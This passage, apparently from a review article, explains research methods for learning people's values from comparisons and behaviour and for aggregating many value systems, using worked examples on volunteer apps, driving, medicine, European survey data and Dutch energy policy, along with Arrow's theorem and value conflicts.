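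y = exp(A_v(τ)) / (exp(A_v(τ)) + exp(A_v(τ′))).

A y of 0.5 means the two are equally good. Comparing the city centre with the motorway gives 0.57 for efficiency, a slight advantage, and 0.31 for sustainability, a clearer disadvantage. These degrees are essential because knowing only which route is better would not show how much efficiency the driver has to give up for how much sustainability.

A neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers) then assigns a reward to each step. The program adds up the rewards, computes the y they imply, and adjusts the network to bring that y closer to the expert's. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the fit is perfect and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned alignment of those trajectories differs from the true one only by a constant, so their ranking is correct. If the reward is a weighted sum of p features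 of each step, p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough in principle, so four would be enough for fuel, comfort and time.

#### Learning the weights

The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Here the groundings are already fixed, so only the weights have to be learned.

1. The program starts with arbitrary weights.
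2. It computes the policy that suits an agent with those weights.
3. It compares how often this policy takes each action in each state with how often the observed agent does.
4. It changes the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats from step 2.

The team tested both parts in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent dealing with a fire in a tall building has two values, professionalism and proximity. Professionalism means following good practice, such as having the right equipment ready before containing a fire, and proximity means saving as many people as possible even at great risk. In Roadworld, drivers who give different weights to sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross part of Shanghai's road network. The accuracies below are the share of 1,000 random pairs of trajectories for which the learned ranking matched the true one.

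| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,200 states, 7 actions | 714 road segments |
| Comparisons for each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy with learned meanings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

In Firefighters, the program recovered the weights almost exactly. For instance, it estimated 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

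These results are excellent, but the conditions were very favourable. The y values came from the true alignment functions, with no human error. In the second part, the program had access to each agent's complete policy rather than a sample of its behaviour. A community of volunteers won't supply 10,000 exact numbers for every value on its list. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could rate trajectories on a scale instead, which is more realistic but loses some information. For example, if people use the full scale from 1 to 5 for both comfort and safety, the worst lapse in comfort will look as serious as the worst lapse in safety.

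### Groups with different priorities

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns one grounding for a whole society, sorts the members into clusters with similar weights, and learns a policy for each cluster. The clusters are a compromise between a separate set of weights for every member, which is hard to survey, and a single set for everyone, which can misrepresent most of them.

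Three measures describe how good such a result is:

- Coherence is the share of comparisons about single values on which the learned grounding agrees with the members.
- Representativeness is the share of members' overall preferences that the weights of their cluster reproduce.
- Conciseness is the share of pairs that the two most similar clusters rank differently. If it is close to zero, two of the clusters are nearly duplicates.

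More clusters tend to raise representativeness and lower conciseness. The program balances the two by minimising (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), and it prioritises finding the most coherent grounding.

The program forms the clusters by alternating between assigning each member to the cluster whose weights best reproduce her preferences and adjusting the grounding and weights to fit the new assignment. Occasional random changes keep it from settling too early on a poor solution, and clusters without members are removed. Agents then try out the learned policies in the simulation. From time to time, a random group of members compares some of the resulting trajectories, both for each value and overall, and the program revises the clusters, the grounding and the policies.

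One test used a smaller version of Firefighters with 15 simulated members, three for each of five sets of weights. The other had 28 members, two for each of 14 sets of weights, who cared about a car's achievement (reaching its destination), safety and comfort. The table compares the full method with an earlier version without follow-up questions, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that learns policies for many possible weights but doesn't look for clusters. All figures are averages over ten runs.

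| Measure | No follow-up questions | PbMORL | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: representativeness | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Firefighters: coherence, professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Firefighters: conciseness | 0.163 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| Car: representativeness | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Car: coherence, safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| Car: coherence, comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
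| Car: conciseness | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

The full method found four or five clusters among the firefighters and four to six in the car society, and represented the members best in both. Without follow-up questions, the policies were useless in both simulations because the learned rewards didn't carry over to situations the original comparisons hadn't covered.

The coherence of 0.748 for comfort is worrying, though. All 28 members had exactly the same idea of comfort, so a perfect score was possible, but the learned grounding still didn't match their judgments on about a quarter of the comparisons. In a real society, the same score could mean that the program had learned badly or that people meant different things by "comfort", and we couldn't tell which from the score alone.

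The method depends on people meaning the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable in fields such as medicine, but their paper on individual agents mentions Osman and d'Inverno's two readings of fairness as a case where it fails. If someone pooled the single parents and the older people's volunteers from uHelp, the program would look for a single meaning of fairness that as few of them as possible would object to. It might then put the volunteers in a cluster of people who care little about fairness, although they care a great deal about a different kind of fairness.

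Every member in these experiments was a program. The same group has tested an earlier version of the method on real data, but only for one-off choices, not sequences of actions.

### Doctors and four principles

The Hospital del Mar study starts with real people and focuses on what values mean. It covers the four principles of medical ethics, which include beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, presents the design. Four of the nine authors work at the hospital's research institute.

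According to Osman, the team is compiling patient cases. Each case consists of the patient's state according to a set of criteria, an action, and the change in the patient's state afterwards. Doctors mark whether the action promoted, demoted or didn't affect each of the four principles. For example, a woman in severe pain might receive a strong opioid. Her pain falls from 8 to 3 out of 10, but she becomes too drowsy to discuss her treatment. A doctor would probably mark beneficence as promoted and autonomy as demoted, and colleagues might well disagree about non-maleficence.

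A program then uses an evolutionary strategy to search for the formula that best reproduces the doctors' marks for each principle. Such searches generally start with a set of candidate formulas, keep those that fit the data best, and make small random changes to them to produce new candidates. One candidate for autonomy might be "demoted if alertness falls by two points or more". The marks for the drowsy patient would count in its favour, but the marks for another drowsy patient who had left clear written instructions might count against it.

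An advantage of a formula over a neural network is that doctors can read it. Fitting the formula to cases also guards against errors like the reversed formula for reciprocity, which would have done badly on any set of cases where people had marked greed as a failure.

The method also has drawbacks. The marks give a direction but no degree, so they don't show how much autonomy a given reduction in pain is worth. Many formulas may fit a small collection of cases equally well. The result will also describe the doctors' understanding of autonomy, which may differ from their patients'. Osman reports that the annotation is under way and the search comes next, so her account and the design paper explain the study's method but don't show how well it works.

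### Why behaviour leaves the values open

Suppose that Marta coordinates volunteers for uHelp and has to send someone to a member who needs help. Ana could be there in 10 minutes and has done 4 tasks this month. Ben would need 40 minutes and has done 2. Marta sends Ana. Here are two explanations, each consisting of a meaning and a weight for both values:

- Marta cares equally about speed and fairness (weights 0.5 and 0.5). Speed means a short wait, with a score of −wait/10. Fairness means an even workload, with a score of −tasks. Ana's total is 0.5 · (−1) + 0.5 · (−4) = −2.5, and Ben's is 0.5 · (−4) + 0.5 · (−2) = −3.
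- Marta cares only about fairness (weights 0 and 1), but she thinks that leaving people waiting is itself unfair. Her score for fairness is −(tasks + wait/10)/2, which gives −2.5 for Ana and −3 for Ben.

Both explanations reduce to the same formula, −0.05 · wait − 0.5 · tasks, so they predict the same choice between any volunteers, and observing Marta for longer would not show which is right. But they can lead to different decisions when somebody uses the result for another purpose. If the community decides that speed shouldn't count for errands that aren't urgent, Marta would send Ben under the first explanation and still send Ana under the second.

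Asking Marta which of the two choices is fairer would settle the matter. This is why meanings are learned from separate comparisons. However, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same grounding for everyone. If the community thinks of fairness as an even workload and Marta doesn't, their method would give her weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which would predict her choices perfectly but be wrong about what she values.

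Roadworld shows that the weights can remain uncertain even when the meanings are right. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The estimated weights produced the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, because fast roads also tend to save fuel, so the driver's choices hardly distinguish efficiency from sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the error to this correlation, but the drivers' consistency probably contributed too. They always took the best route, so their choices showed which route was best but not how much better it was. The simulated firefighters sometimes chose the second-best action, which revealed how close it was to the best.

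The error is harmless as long as the program only has to reproduce these routes, but on random pairs of routes the estimated weights gave the wrong answer about 5 per cent of the time. A new low-emission zone could also make the fastest roads less fuel-efficient, and the program would then sometimes sacrifice speed to save fuel, which this driver doesn't value.

People's values are also hard to infer from their actions because their beliefs are unknown. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. A program that knows he hates anchovies can infer a mistake, but it would first have to learn this about him.

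De Font-Reaulx is more concerned about values that people never get to show. For example, he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. These values matter more as systems become more powerful. A program that picks songs needs only information about its user's taste in music, but a more capable system may bring about situations that nobody has ever faced.

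His solution is to infer values from other values. People can tell that a stranger wouldn't want the scorpion because they know that the stranger cares about his health. Similarly, Miriam values a flu vaccination because she values not having the flu. On his account, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. If Miriam rates having the flu at −10 and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent, being vaccinated is worth −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 to her. A system using standard inverse reinforcement learning might infer that she just enjoys being vaccinated, and so learn nothing about her attitude to the flu.

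This is a plausible account of how people understand strangers, and it would help with values that behaviour never reveals. But the behaviour a program does observe would still be ambiguous. Miriam may have had the injection because her employer requires it or because she visits her grandmother every week, and each explanation implies different values in other situations. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do about a value that depends on a false belief, such as when someone smokes only because he thinks it is harmless.

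### Letting people correct the result

Osman and d'Inverno give the usual reply to these problems, that people should approve or correct what the software has learned. Liscio and colleagues describe how this might work. A woman called Amber takes part in an online consultation about Covid-19 rules, and the software finds that her value system is quite different from the group's. An assistant program looks for the reason. The list of values may lack one she cares about, the software may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the others. The assistant shows her the values it found in her arguments and asks specific questions, such as why she voted for a certain proposal. Amber may discover an error, or she may conclude that she does disagree with the majority.

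Corrections can supply information that behaviour doesn't contain. Marta can explain that she thinks it is unfair to keep people waiting. A Roadworld driver who sees a weight of 0.148 for sustainability can object that she has never thought about fuel.

But this is somewhat circular, because researchers turned to behaviour when people's statements about their own values proved unreliable, and they now rely on those statements to correct what the behaviour suggested. A driver with a true weight of 0 might accept the 0.148, or even ask for more, because she likes to think of herself as someone who cares about the environment. Liscio and colleagues recommend asking about concrete choices instead of values in general, which should reduce the problem. They also warn that some people may mislead the software on purpose.

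The evidence on whether people can make good corrections is indirect. Amber is a hypothetical case in a position paper. The crowd workers in the Axies study found the lists of values comprehensible, but understanding a list is much easier than noticing an error in an estimate of one's own values. In the car simulation from the society experiments, follow-up questions raised representativeness from 0.771 to 0.908, but the simulated members knew their own values perfectly and always reported them correctly. The result therefore shows how much corrections help if people can give them.

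Whether people can correct their profiles also depends on what they see. Three weights are easy to read, but the grounding behind them may be a neural network that a driver can't understand. Specialists have some tools for examining it. IIIA-CSIC, the Barcelona institute where Osman works, announced a talk in which Liscio proposed techniques for checking whether a program that recognises values in text has learned what they mean in a particular context. For everyone else, predictions about concrete cases are probably better than weights or formulas. Marta could judge the statement "you would call Ben the fairer choice here" in a few seconds. Researchers could easily test whether such corrections work by planting errors in people's profiles and counting how many they find.

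## Combining the values of people who disagree

Even if a program had learned every member's values correctly, the members would still want different things. But a uHelp community has one app with one set of rules, and a municipality has one energy policy, so aggregation has to combine the members' separate value systems into one.

### What people disagree about

Two members of a uHelp community can both want fairness but disagree about it. They may mean different things by the word, as the single parents and the older people's volunteers did. They may mean the same thing but differ over how important it is. For example, one of them might accept an uneven workload if help came faster. Or they may differ only over which acts promote fairness, as when one expects a rota to even out the work and the other expects people to swap out of their shifts until the same two volunteers do all of it.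 A month's trial of the rota could settle this last disagreement, but no trial can settle what fairness means or how much it should count.

Data about values often mix what people mean by a value with their beliefs about how acts affect it. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, describe two people who both put security first, although one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. They may both take security to mean a low risk of being shot and disagree about how guns affect that risk, or one may mean being able to defend herself while the other means fewer guns on the street. If a program records only that gun ownership scores +1 for security with one of them and −1 with the other, its data are the same in both cases. The average score is 0, which describes a society that puts security first and is indifferent to guns, a view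 that neither person holds.

Abia and colleagues therefore recommend combining people's interpretations of a value only when these are fairly close. Otherwise, a designer can split the value in two, for instance into public and private security, and let people weight each one. A designer can also leave a value out of the collective value system if people's interpretations of it vary beyond a set limit. The resulting system is incomplete, but it doesn't attribute to people a view that none of them holds.

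### The value system closest to everyone's

*Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa et al., 2022) proposed what seems to be the first method for aggregating value systems. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio et al., 2024) extended that method and tested it on more data.

The method assumes that all members share one list of values and one list of alternatives, which can be acts or policies. Each member has two tables of numbers. One records how far each alternative promotes each value, so it covers meanings and beliefs about acts together. The other records which values the member prefers. For each kind of table, a program looks for the collective table T that minimises

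U_p = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · |Tᵢ[j] − T[j]|^p )^(1/p),

where Tᵢ[j] is member i's number in cell j, T[j] is the collective number in that cell, and wᵢ is the member's influence. The parameter p is at least 1 and determines how much large differences count compared with small ones. As p goes to infinity, U_p becomes the single largest difference between the collective table and any member's, and the influences drop out.

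Suppose three members with equal influence give speed a weight of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0.

| p | Collective weight | Distances of the three members | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 (the median) | 0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 (the mean) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 0.6 (midpoint of the extremes) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

For p = 2, a program only has to take the weighted mean of each cell. For p = 1 and p = ∞, it can use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. For other values of p, Lera-Leri and colleagues use an algorithm that solves a series of p = 2 problems, adjusting the weights each time until the result converges.

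Following earlier work in social choice theory (the study of collective decisions), they call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total distance, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the largest distance. With p = 1, the third member could give any weight from 0.3 upwards without changing the result. With p = ∞, the second member's weight doesn't affect the result. If 97 more people joined and also gave speed a weight of 0.3, the mean would fall to 0.306, but the egalitarian weight would stay at 0.6.

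### Thirty-four countries and two values

Both papers use the European Values Study, a large survey of Europeans' beliefs. The members are 34 countries, and the values are religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its people who call religion important, which ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The alternatives are parenthood by homosexual couples and divorce. The papers use religious citizens' opinions of each alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1, as the measure of how far it promotes religiosity, and non-religious citizens' opinions as the measure of how far it promotes permissiveness.

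| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for religiosity, equal influence | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Preference for religiosity, influence by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| Homosexual parenthood promotes permissiveness, influence by population | 0.187 | 0.059 | 0.015 | −0.077 |

When countries are weighted by population, the combined result for Europe favours permissiveness for p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity for p = 3 and above. Large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain pull the result towards permissiveness when p is low, but their size matters less as p grows. At p = ∞ the result depends only on Georgia and Czechia, and is the midpoint of their values, (0.94 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.58.

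Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that when countries have equal influence, religiosity comes first for every p. For p = 1, this ranking results from an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. Seventeen countries lie below 0.5 and seventeen above, so any number from Lithuania's 0.48 to Russia's 0.51 minimises the total distance. The program returned 0.504, but 0.49 would have been just as good and would have put permissiveness first.

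The egalitarian result isn't unique either. At p = ∞, the 2022 paper gives 0.234 for how far divorce promotes permissiveness, and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. This is probably because the formula counts only the largest difference in the whole table. Non-religious people's opinions of homosexual parenthood run from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so any consensus must be at least 0.775 away from some country's opinion. Any figure for divorce between about −0.01 and 0.32 keeps every country within that distance, so the formula rates 0.159 and 0.234 equally. A designer could fix this by then minimising the next-largest difference, and so on.

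The last row of the table shows a deeper problem. At p = ∞, homosexual parenthood comes out as slightly harmful to permissiveness, which makes little sense. The figure reflects what non-religious people approve of, and that isn't the same as what permissiveness means. It also casts doubt on the word "egalitarian". The philosopher John Rawls, whose principle Lera-Leri and colleagues cite here, was concerned with the people who are worst off in life, whereas this formula favours those whose opinions are most unusual. Homosexual couples are the minority with the most at stake in this example, and the egalitarian setting moves the result against them. (Lera-Leri's team presents the study only as an illustration of the method.)

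### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

The 2024 paper adds a more realistic case. In 2020, residents of Súdwest-Fryslân in the Netherlands each divided 100 points among six options for energy policy and gave their reasons. Researchers estimated 795 individual value systems from these answers. Each value system ranks five values and includes a table of zeros and ones showing which values the person considered relevant to each option.

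| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 3.00 |
| Rank of nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| Rank of leadership, cooperation and self-determination | 3.00 | 2.90–2.91 | 3.00 |
| Relevance of values to options | all 0 | 0.004–0.452 | all 0.5 |

Only settings of p between 1 and ∞ produce a result that a council could use here. With p = 1, no value is relevant to any option, because no combination of value and option got a yes from a majority. The highest share was 45.2 per cent, for leadership as a reason for the municipality to take charge. With p = ∞, all five values tie and each is half relevant to every option, because for every combination at least one person said yes and at least one said no.

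In the study, moving towards the outliers by going from p = 1 to p = ∞ cuts the largest distance in the rankings from 3 places to 2 but raises the average distance by 8 per cent. In the relevance tables, the same change halves the largest distance but raises the average distance sevenfold.

### Who chooses p?

The right p depends on how much a small improvement for many people should count against a large one for a few, which no calculation can determine. Abia and colleagues discuss this choice for participatory budgets, where residents vote on how to spend public money. In Paris, one of the more successful cases, 137,622 people took part in 2023, about 6.5 per cent of the population. A value system for the whole city could help to correct for the residents who did not take part.

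They suggest a high p when a proposal, such as replacing stairs with ramps, matters enormously to a few people and not at all to the rest, and p = 1 when an organiser wants to give little weight to a small group trying to undermine the process. Both suggestions are reasonable, but in each case the organiser first decides which outliers deserve weight and then chooses p accordingly.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot the results for many values of p before choosing one, since the same p can have different effects in different data. In the population-weighted European data, for example, p = 2.5 gives a result closer to the egalitarian one for the judgements of acts, but closer to the utilitarian one for the preferences between values. Plotting the results helps people understand the method, but it also makes the choice of p easier to manipulate. Someone who has seen the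 European result switch from permissiveness to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3 could pick p to get the outcome they want, then defend it as a matter of principle. A group could prevent this by agreeing on p before anyone runs the program.

*A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) describes a way to balance several values of p at once instead of settling on one, with a re-weighting scheme that keeps p = 1 from dominating. Lera-Leri's team would like to let each member choose their own p. But someone would still have to decide how to combine those choices, which is also a value judgement.

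### Arrow's theorem

Some methods for learning values produce only a ranking, like the one the doctors at the Hospital del Mar gave for their four principles. Rankings run into a famous theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose a group has at least two members and at least three values to rank. Arrow proved that no rule for turning the members' rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

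- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, and always gives a complete and consistent order.
- Unanimity (the Pareto condition): if every member ranks value a above value b, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of a and b depends only on how the members order a and b.
- No dictator: there is no member whose preferences between values always become the group's, whatever the others think.

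Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose one member ranks speed above fairness above privacy, another ranks fairness above privacy above speed, and a third ranks privacy above speed above fairness. Two members prefer speed to fairness, two prefer fairness to privacy, and two prefer privacy to speed, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

With the Dutch rankings, p = 2 averages the ranks. Averaging always gives a consistent order but fails independence. Suppose three members rank speed first, fairness second and privacy third, and two others rank fairness first, privacy second and speed third. The average rank is 1.6 for fairness and 1.8 for speed, so fairness wins. If the two others now move privacy to the bottom, speed improves to 1.4 and wins, although nobody has changed whether they rank speed above fairness.

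The theorem doesn't apply to the European example, because with only two values a majority vote meets all the conditions. It also doesn't apply when members rate values with numbers that the group treats as comparable. If the group takes the mean importance of each value and everyone rates speed above fairness, so does the group. The order of the two depends only on the numbers for those two, and nobody is a dictator. The median and the midpoint also meet these conditions.

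Averaging people's weights only works if a 0.8 from one person means the same as a 0.8 from another. Suppose two members give speed 0.5 and fairness 0.4, and a third gives speed 0.1 and fairness 0.9. Fairness wins by an average of 0.57 to 0.37. If the third member avoids extreme numbers and expresses the same opinion as 0.45 and 0.55, speed wins by 0.48 to 0.45. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when people give numbers that can't be compared between them. Making everyone's weights add up to 1 creates a common scale, but it assumes that everyone cares the same amount overall.

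People can also gain by exaggerating when they report their values as numbers. In the example with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the first member can lower the mean from 0.5 to 0.43 and the midpoint from 0.6 to 0.5 by claiming a weight of 0, but she can't lower the median. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change an egalitarian result. This is hard to avoid, because a rule that gives real outliers more influence does the same for people who pretend to be outliers.

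The median can also work badly when there are several weights. If three members each care about only one value, and each about a different one, the median weight of each value is 0.

### Overruling a unanimous group

Because the method aggregates interpretations and preferences separately, it can produce a decision that nobody wants. Suppose Laia and Pere coordinate volunteers and have to choose between phoning one person and messaging everyone. Laia cares mostly about fairness and Pere mostly about speed. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for fairness and the second is for speed.

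| | Weights | Phone one person | Message everyone | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laia | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, −0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.13 against 0.05 |
| Pere | 0.1, 0.9 | −0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.13 against 0.05 |
| Mean of both | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15, −0.15 | 0.25, 0.25 | −0.15 against 0.25 |

Laia and Pere would both phone, but the collective value system recommends messaging everyone. It gives Laia's opinion about speed as much influence as Pere's, although she hardly cares about speed and he cares about little else.

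Abia and colleagues propose a principle, minimal decision divergence, that would prevent this. The program would look for the value system whose ranking of the acts differs least from the members' own rankings. Laia and Pere agree on the ranking, so it would recommend phoning. Nobody has built such a program yet. They expect the principle to suit cases with few possible acts, since computation grows with the number of acts. For longer lists, they suggest using a sample of the acts.

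### Several agreements instead of one

A single consensus may represent nobody, as in the example of gun ownership. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let a population split into groups, each with its own agreement. Every member has an agent that knows their interpretations and weights, and also two limits on how far a group's version may differ from these. The agents then proceed as follows:

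1. Two agents connect if both their interpretations and their weights are close enough for the stricter of the two.
2. Each agent moves its numbers a little towards those of its neighbours and a little back towards what its own member originally wanted.
3. Agents drop neighbours who are now too far away and connect to others who have come within range.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, with an ever weaker pull towards the original numbers, until all connected agents have the same value system.

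Under certain technical conditions, each group ends up with the value system that maximises the sum of its members' utilities. For interpretations, a member's utility falls with the square of the distance between their interpretation and the group's. The difference in each cell is divided by 1 − ω before squaring, where ω is the member's weight for the value, so utility falls faster for values the member cares about more. In one example, four friends rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The plain mean is 3.5, but an agreement among all four would be about 3.06, mainly because the second friend cares most about safety. If Laia and Pere shared such an agreement, it would be closer to her interpretation of fairness and his interpretation of speed, and they would phone.

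Hernández-Sánchez's team tested the method on the same survey of countries and on 876 residents from the Dutch consultation. They derived the limits from the distances between all pairs of members.

| Limit set at | Groups of residents | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

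They consider eight groups the best compromise for the residents. With eight groups, the average distance between the weights of people in the same group is 0.08, compared with 0.25 when everyone is in one group. The eight agreements lead to very different policies. Becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands, for example, comes first in one group and last in another.

When split in two, the countries form a mainly eastern group, which includes Italy and Portugal and leans towards religiosity, and a mainly western group, which leans towards permissiveness. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write that the religious group rates both divorce and homosexual parenthood more highly, but they have probably swapped the labels, because the figures for individual countries in the 2022 paper show the opposite.

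They report a substantial improvement in individual utilities over the single consensus of Lera-Leri's team. Some improvement is inevitable, because people in smaller, more similar groups have to compromise less, and if each of the 876 people were in a separate group, everyone's utility would be perfect. A fairer comparison would penalize each extra group. The researchers also set everyone's limits themselves. In practice people would have to state their own, and someone who understated her flexibility could keep the agreement closer to her views.

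The larger difficulty is that Súdwest-Fryslân still needs an energy policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, if the groups live apart, and campaigns aimed at particular groups. Separate policies work for some decisions, and uHelp could run two communities with different ideas of fairness. But a municipality either becomes a national energy supplier or doesn't, so the eight groups would have to negotiate or vote. Negotiation would be easier to organise because the method reduces 876 positions to eight.

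### Agreement by argument

Osman and d'Inverno propose negotiation alongside aggregation. Members would discuss how important values are and the conditions in their property nodes. The 2023 paper doesn't specify how software would support this.

Discussion can lead to solutions that no formula would find. Suppose the single parents and the older people's volunteers merged their communities. Averaging would give the limit on requests moderate importance, which would still somewhat discourage the 85-year-old man from asking. In a meeting, someone might propose that the limit apply only to members who are able to volunteer, and both sides might accept that completely. No value of p leads to this condition, because it was in nobody's value system before the meeting.

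On the other hand, discussion is slow, and the same people may reach a different result on another day. Abia and colleagues also point to groupthink, where pressure to agree silences dissent, and to polarisation, where talking pushes people towards more extreme positions. The people who take part may also not be typical. The Delphi method avoids some of these problems by having experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of all the answers, and then answer again, for several rounds.

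The two approaches also work well together. Abia and colleagues cite evidence that discussion can bring people to agree on what the question is even when they don't agree on the answer. This makes aggregation easier because the members are then weighting the same thing. Discussion can also help avoid the problem Arrow's theorem identifies. If everyone comes to see the options as points on one line, such as from more to less municipal control, and prefers options closer to their own favourite, majority voting no longer produces cycles.

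### Merging whole taxonomies

In their 2023 agenda, Osman and d'Inverno also called for a method that merges the members' entire value taxonomies, with their labels, structure and conditions. Neither Lera-Leri's method nor the decentralised one does this, since both start from a shared list of values and alternatives and combine only numbers. In 2026, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues knew of no work on aggregating value systems except that of Lera-Leri's team.

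There are good reasons why this is hard:

- The program has to know which nodes correspond. Two people can use the label "fairness" for different conditions, or different labels for the same condition.
- The combined graph may contain a loop. If one person treats equality as a form of justice and another treats justice as a form of equality, putting their arrows together breaks the rule that a taxonomy has no loops.
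- A missing node is ambiguous. If the volunteers give an even workload 0.9 and an equal number of parents never mention it, the mean is 0.45 if silence means indifference and 0.9 if it means they have no opinion.
- Conditions don't have averages. There is nothing halfway between a limit on requests and an even division of tasks.

Combining members' importances can make them inconsistent, even when the members' graphs are identical. Suppose fairness has two child nodes, and its importance is their mean. Three members give the child nodes importances of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 0 and 0, which makes fairness 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The medians are 0 for each child node but 0.5 for fairness. The midpoints are 0.5 for each child node but 0.25 for fairness. Only the means are consistent, since all three are 1/3. A designer who prefers another p could aggregate just the lowest nodes and recalculate the importances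 above them.

### What the losing side can accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that a group should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection "despite widespread variation in people's moral beliefs" (quoted by Osman and d'Inverno), and doubts that it should look for the correct values. He follows Rawls in arguing that reasonable people hold different moral beliefs and will continue to do so. Even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, she could not expect everyone else to recognise it, and building it into machines anyway would amount to imposing it on them. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles: looking for ones that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society;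 and using social choice methods to combine people's views.

This standard differs from closeness. All three members may think a weight of 0.5 for speed is wrong even if it is close to each of their own. A member may also accept a result far from her own because she agreed to the procedure. The parents and the volunteers could both accept that nobody should lose access to help through old age, the parents because they will be old one day and the volunteers because that principle is why they joined.

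Gabriel's standard doesn't settle the choice of p, though. Behind the veil of ignorance, a cautious person would choose p = ∞ in case she turned out to be the outlier, while someone who cared about her average prospects would choose p = 1. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi had much the same disagreement about how to distribute goods, and neither convinced the other.

Whatever the procedure, some members will end up under values they don't share. They don't have to change their value systems, but they may want to leave. Leaving is easy for a user of a volunteer app, harder for a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân, and hardest for a patient. Liscio and colleagues therefore argue that people need explicit ways to challenge the outcome. Amber, whose values differ from the group's in their Covid-19 example, could ask the organisers to move the aggregation from the utilitarian setting towards the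 egalitarian one. If they refuse, they could at least tell her how far the result is from her values and how many others are as far from it.

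## How a single agent decides when values conflict

An agent that knows exactly what its user and the community value can still face a hard choice, because the two value systems may favor different actions or two of the user's own values may conflict. The agent should first check whether the conflict comes from the values themselves or only from the actions it has considered so far.

### Values that always conflict

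*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) defines conflict by the effects of actions. Each value has a value state, a number for how well it is currently satisfied. Two values conflict over an action in a particular situation if the action raises the state of one and lowers the state of the other. They conform if the action moves both in the same direction.

For example, someone who values frugality and quality can buy a flimsy plastic table for $100 or a sturdy wooden one for $200. Buying the plastic table is good for frugality and bad for quality. If the shop takes 50 per cent off the wooden table, buying that one is good for both. An agent that concluded from the original prices that its user must choose between frugality and quality would overlook this option.

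Two values conflict inherently if every action, in every situation, either promotes one and demotes the other or affects neither. Chhogyal and colleagues give the example of a free market economy and a regulated economy, since a tariff on imports promotes regulation by restricting the market. If two values both conflict inherently with a third, they are always promoted or demoted together, so Chhogyal and colleagues treat them as one value. Each value therefore has at most one inherent opposite.

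This makes it possible to compare value systems without listing any actions. A set of values is inconsistent if it contains an inherently conflicting pair, and two sets conflict if one contains the opposite of a value in the other. An agent could run this check on its user's values and the community's. If it found such a pair, it could stop looking for an action that promotes both values, because none could exist.

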